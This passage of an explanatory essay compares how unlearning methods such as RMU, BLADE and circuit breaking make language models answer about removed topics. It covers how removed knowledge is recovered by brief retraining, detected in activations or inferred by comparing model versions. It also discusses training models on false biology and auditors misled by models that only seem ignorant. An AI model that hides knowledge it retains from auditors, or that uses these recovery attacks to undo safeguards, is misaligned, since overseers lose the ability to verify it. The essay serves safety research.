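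That obstacle protects a model that lacks the knowledge but does little for one that merely can't express it. When the researchers trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. An attacker could undo circuit breaking without any biology text. So gibberish helps attackers most when the removal was shallow, and in that case the shallow removal is a bigger problem for the developers than the gibberish.

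Some developers disclose much less than Li and colleagues did. *Deep Ignorance* found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but none said precisely what or how much they had removed. If such a company used unlearning and its model wrote nonsense about one branch of chemistry, outsiders would learn something the company had not disclosed.

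### BLADE's defence of gibberish

*BLADE* argues that when the material is private, copyrighted or hazardous, an obviously empty answer can be better than a plausible wrong one. In one supporting example, Llama-2-7B models that had unlearned the Harry Potter books by different methods were asked who, according to the Riddles' cook, was arrested for the murders. The correct answer is Frank Bryce. The RMU model replied "Dobby", a character in the same books, and the BLADE model replied "197".

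Somebody who hadn't read the books might believe "Dobby" but wouldn't believe "197". But if the question had asked how many people attended a feast, "197" would have been convincing. Whether an answer looks like gibberish therefore depends on the question as well as the unlearning method.

The paper also doesn't show how often the answers are evidently empty, only that the model "sometimes" produces strings that aren't language. The language model that judged the answers rated their quality only on questions about retained material. On the forget set it checked only whether the answer leaked the removed knowledge, so an invented answer and a string of symbols would both have passed.

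The other half of the defence, that an empty answer signals absent knowledge, is doubtful. The researchers trained each unlearned model on its forget set again for a single pass. BLADE's combined score for forgetting and usefulness fell by 69% on average, and that of PDU, its strongest rival, fell by 61%. The researchers didn't give the same training to a model that had never seen the texts, so the drop could reflect either recovered knowledge or new learning. They attribute it to BLADE changing the model just enough to remove the visible traces, which leaves no safety margin. If so, gibberish shows that the model failed to produce an answer but doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

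### Turning gibberish into "I don't know"

*BLADE* says that developers could easily convert the gibberish into a standard "I don't know" while the model generates its reply, but it doesn't report a test of this.

Replacing gibberish with a message might well be easy for BLADE, since a small program could monitor the model's uncertainty and show the message when it rises. It would be harder for other methods. NPO's gibberish comes with almost no uncertainty, so the program would need to examine the text instead. The RMU model gave one sentence of sound advice on bacteria before becoming incoherent, so the program would have to withdraw words that the user had already read. The program would also show the message on harmless questions that the model answers with gibberish because of over-forgetting, and anyone with the weights could run the model without the program.

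Even if the conversion worked perfectly, the replies would still reveal the removed subject, though users would no longer have to read nonsense. If the program replaced every broken answer with the same sentence, that sentence would appear for exactly the questions that used to get gibberish.

The message can conceal something only if the model also uses it for ordinary reasons. To put invented figures on this, suppose the developers removed 1 topic in 100, and that the model breaks down on 90% of questions about removed topics and 1% of questions about intact ones. The table shows how likely it is that the topic was removed after one suspicious reply:

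| Reply on a removed topic | How often the model gives it for ordinary reasons | Probability that the topic was removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Never | 48% |
| A message reserved for removed topics | Never | 48% |
| "I don't know", hard questions | 20% of questions | 4% |
| "I don't know", easy questions | 0.5% of questions | 38% |

The "I don't know" replies in the third row look less suspicious than gibberish but can reveal nearly as much, because an outsider chooses the questions and can ask things so basic that any working model would know the answer, such as whether bacteria are alive. Using only the text of such replies, Au and colleagues' search program found the names that developers had removed.

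### When one person asks to be forgotten

Secrecy matters much more when the removed knowledge concerns one private person. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted, and according to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), such requests led to the development of unlearning. Suppose a woman uses that right, and the model afterwards writes normally about everyone else but produces gibberish when given her name. Anyone who types her name will learn that the company once held data about her and probably removed it at her request. If she is hiding from a former partner, that could be exactly what she wanted to conceal.

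An outsider searching for a removed subject has to try many topics, but someone curious about this woman already knows what to ask. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, found the same asymmetry in image classifiers, where an attacker could learn much more by querying with the forgotten images than with unrelated ones.

In her case, the goal is for the model to treat her name like one it has never seen. Developers could check this by asking about her and about a hundred invented people, then seeing whether anyone can pick out the answers about her. "I don't know" passes if the model says it about every unknown person, but not if it says it only about people who asked for deletion. An invented biography might also pass if the model makes up biographies for unknown names, but it would be unfair to her because it would make false claims about a real person. After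 Peleg and colleagues removed a singer's legal history, two of the models invented scandals about the singer.

Golatkar and colleagues proposed a way to measure both kinds of failure. They trained an attack to tell, from a network's uncertainty, whether an image had been in its training data. They then compared the attack's success rate on the forgotten images against the unlearned network and against a retrained one. A higher rate on the unlearned network means that information remains. A lower rate is also a bad sign, because the forgotten images now look even less familiar than images the network has never seen. Their earlier method, which added noise to the weights, seemed to have the second problem.

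*BLADE*'s results on the fictitious authors in TOFU show the same pattern. Its scores on a group of similar attacks were 88.4, 50.5 and 56.5 when it removed 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. Negative scores mean that the attacks still detect the forgotten data, and large positive ones nominally mean over-forgetting. *BLADE* dismisses this reading because the model still answers well on the material it should keep. But the question is whether the removed authors stand out, and good answers about other authors don't settle that.

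Natural-looking answers won't protect the woman from someone who kept an old copy of the model. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) studies how much extra information the deletion of a record leaks. Its attack compares the model's outputs before and after the deletion. The attack reached an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on classifiers that generalise well, meaning that they treat training records and new records almost alike. If the old copy gave the woman's workplace, a fluent answer about her from the new model is still a change that such an attack could use.

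### What fluent text leaves visible

A confident falsehood is easy to catch when the facts are public. Based on Yi-34B's scores before and after RMU, an outsider who asked 20 WMDP biology questions would expect roughly 15 right answers from the intact model and 6 from the unlearned one, however fluent the answers were. The outsider would also need to check other subjects, because a weak model might do badly at biology without having unlearned anything. Fluent falsehoods are harder to catch when no answer key exists, as with a private person's address.

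Unlearning can also leave traces inside a model that writes normally. Chen and colleagues trained one classifier on the text of answers and another on the activations from which the model computes its logits. After RMU, the activation classifier was considerably more accurate, and they found traces in the activations even where the text was no longer a reliable sign of unlearning. Even ELM, which aims at fluency, disturbs the activations in the early layers. Anyone with the weights can check for these traces, but customers of a commercial service can't.

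Golatkar and colleagues express the general point as an inequality:

$$I(D_f;\, \text{outputs}) \le I(D_f;\, \text{weights})$$

Here *D*<sub>f</sub> is the forget set, and *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The outputs are computed from the weights, so they can't reveal more about the forget set than the weights do, but they can reveal much less. A developer can shrink the left side by hiding an answer or adding noise to it, without changing the right side. Golatkar and colleagues write that this "is not proper forgetting", because the information is still in the model.

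The most serious objection to training a model to sound ignorant is that auditors then have more trouble telling whether the knowledge is gone. An auditor who reads a hundred fluent statements of ignorance may conclude that the removal succeeded. The model that Eldan and Russinovich trained to forget Harry Potter could have misled such an auditor, since it wrote fluently but retained most of its knowledge of the books.

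Gibberish could mislead the same auditor, however. A model that can't finish a sentence about viruses seems to have lost its knowledge of them, but the RMU models still had some of it. Gibberish may even mislead more people than fluent ignorance does, because it looks like permanent damage. Nobody seems to have tested which kind of text fools auditors more often. A careful auditor would avoid relying on either by trying to restore the knowledge. Golatkar and colleagues measured how quickly each network relearned its forgotten images and compared it with a network that had never seen them. Two methods did badly on this test, although they had done well when judged by the networks' errors on a person whose images were all meant to be forgotten.

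### What a model that never read the subject says

Fluent methods try to imitate a model that never read the forget set, so it would help to know what such a model writes. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are the obvious ones to check. The researchers trained them from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data.

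The researchers didn't train the models to hold conversations, and their tests measured which answers the models rated most likely, without asking for written ones. In one test, they gave the model each possible answer separately and compared the probabilities it assigned, adjusting for length. The filtered models did no better than chance at picking out the right answer. A fluent but ignorant model should produce this result, but the result doesn't show whether the model would guess, hedge or admit that it didn't know.

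The filtered models scored higher than the circuit-breaking models on the multiple-choice questions, so by the usual standard they had forgotten less. This may be partly because a model can answer some of the questions correctly without knowing any biology. The researchers found that always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46% on the WMDP biology questions. To reduce this effect, they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

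A model that knows no virology but can still read might therefore score well above 25% on the full test. RMU left Zephyr-7B at 31%, which may mean the model lost the ability to use clues such as length along with its knowledge. If so, developers who tune their methods until the score reaches 25% are removing more than knowledge. The researchers didn't test RMU this way, so this is only an inference.

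TOFU gives a better view of the writing because its creators supply models that never saw the removed authors. *BLADE* reports that a retrained Llama-3.2-1B shared about 40% of its words with the true answers, as measured by ROUGE-L, while the BLADE model shared about 4%. The retrained model had learned from the remaining authors how such answers are usually worded. If asked where a removed novelist was born, it would probably write a normal sentence with the wrong city.

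The ideal model therefore seems to invent plausible facts, which is the behavior BLADE's defenders fear. Copying it faithfully hides the removal well but sometimes misleads users, while training the model to admit ignorance makes its answers more honest but reveals which subject was removed. Honesty and concealment conflict unless the original model already admits ignorance about things it has never heard of. An unlearned model that did the same would then be both honest and hard to distinguish from a retrained one. LUNAR relies on this when it uses the model's own replies to questions about invented countries and creatures.

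Some developers might be tempted to teach the model false biology, so that an attacker gets convincing but useless instructions. *Deep Ignorance* tests a version of this approach, in which a language model rewrote the biology forget set in two ways. One rewrite contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other was so distorted that it kept returning to high-school cell biology. The false documents were then mixed into the last phase of training.

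The models relearned the real material slightly more slowly under attack, but the researchers found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the field to exploit clues in the questions. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately didn't give the models a consistent set of false beliefs. An expert would probably have caught such a model contradicting itself, but a student might have missed the contradictions and learned the errors.

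The researchers released their filtered and unfiltered models, along with versions that use circuit breaking. Someone could give all of them the same conversational training, ask each the same few hundred questions about viruses, and publish the replies. That would show whether a model that never learned the subject answers with guesses or with "I don't know", and whether the methods that produce fluent replies are imitating the right behaviour.
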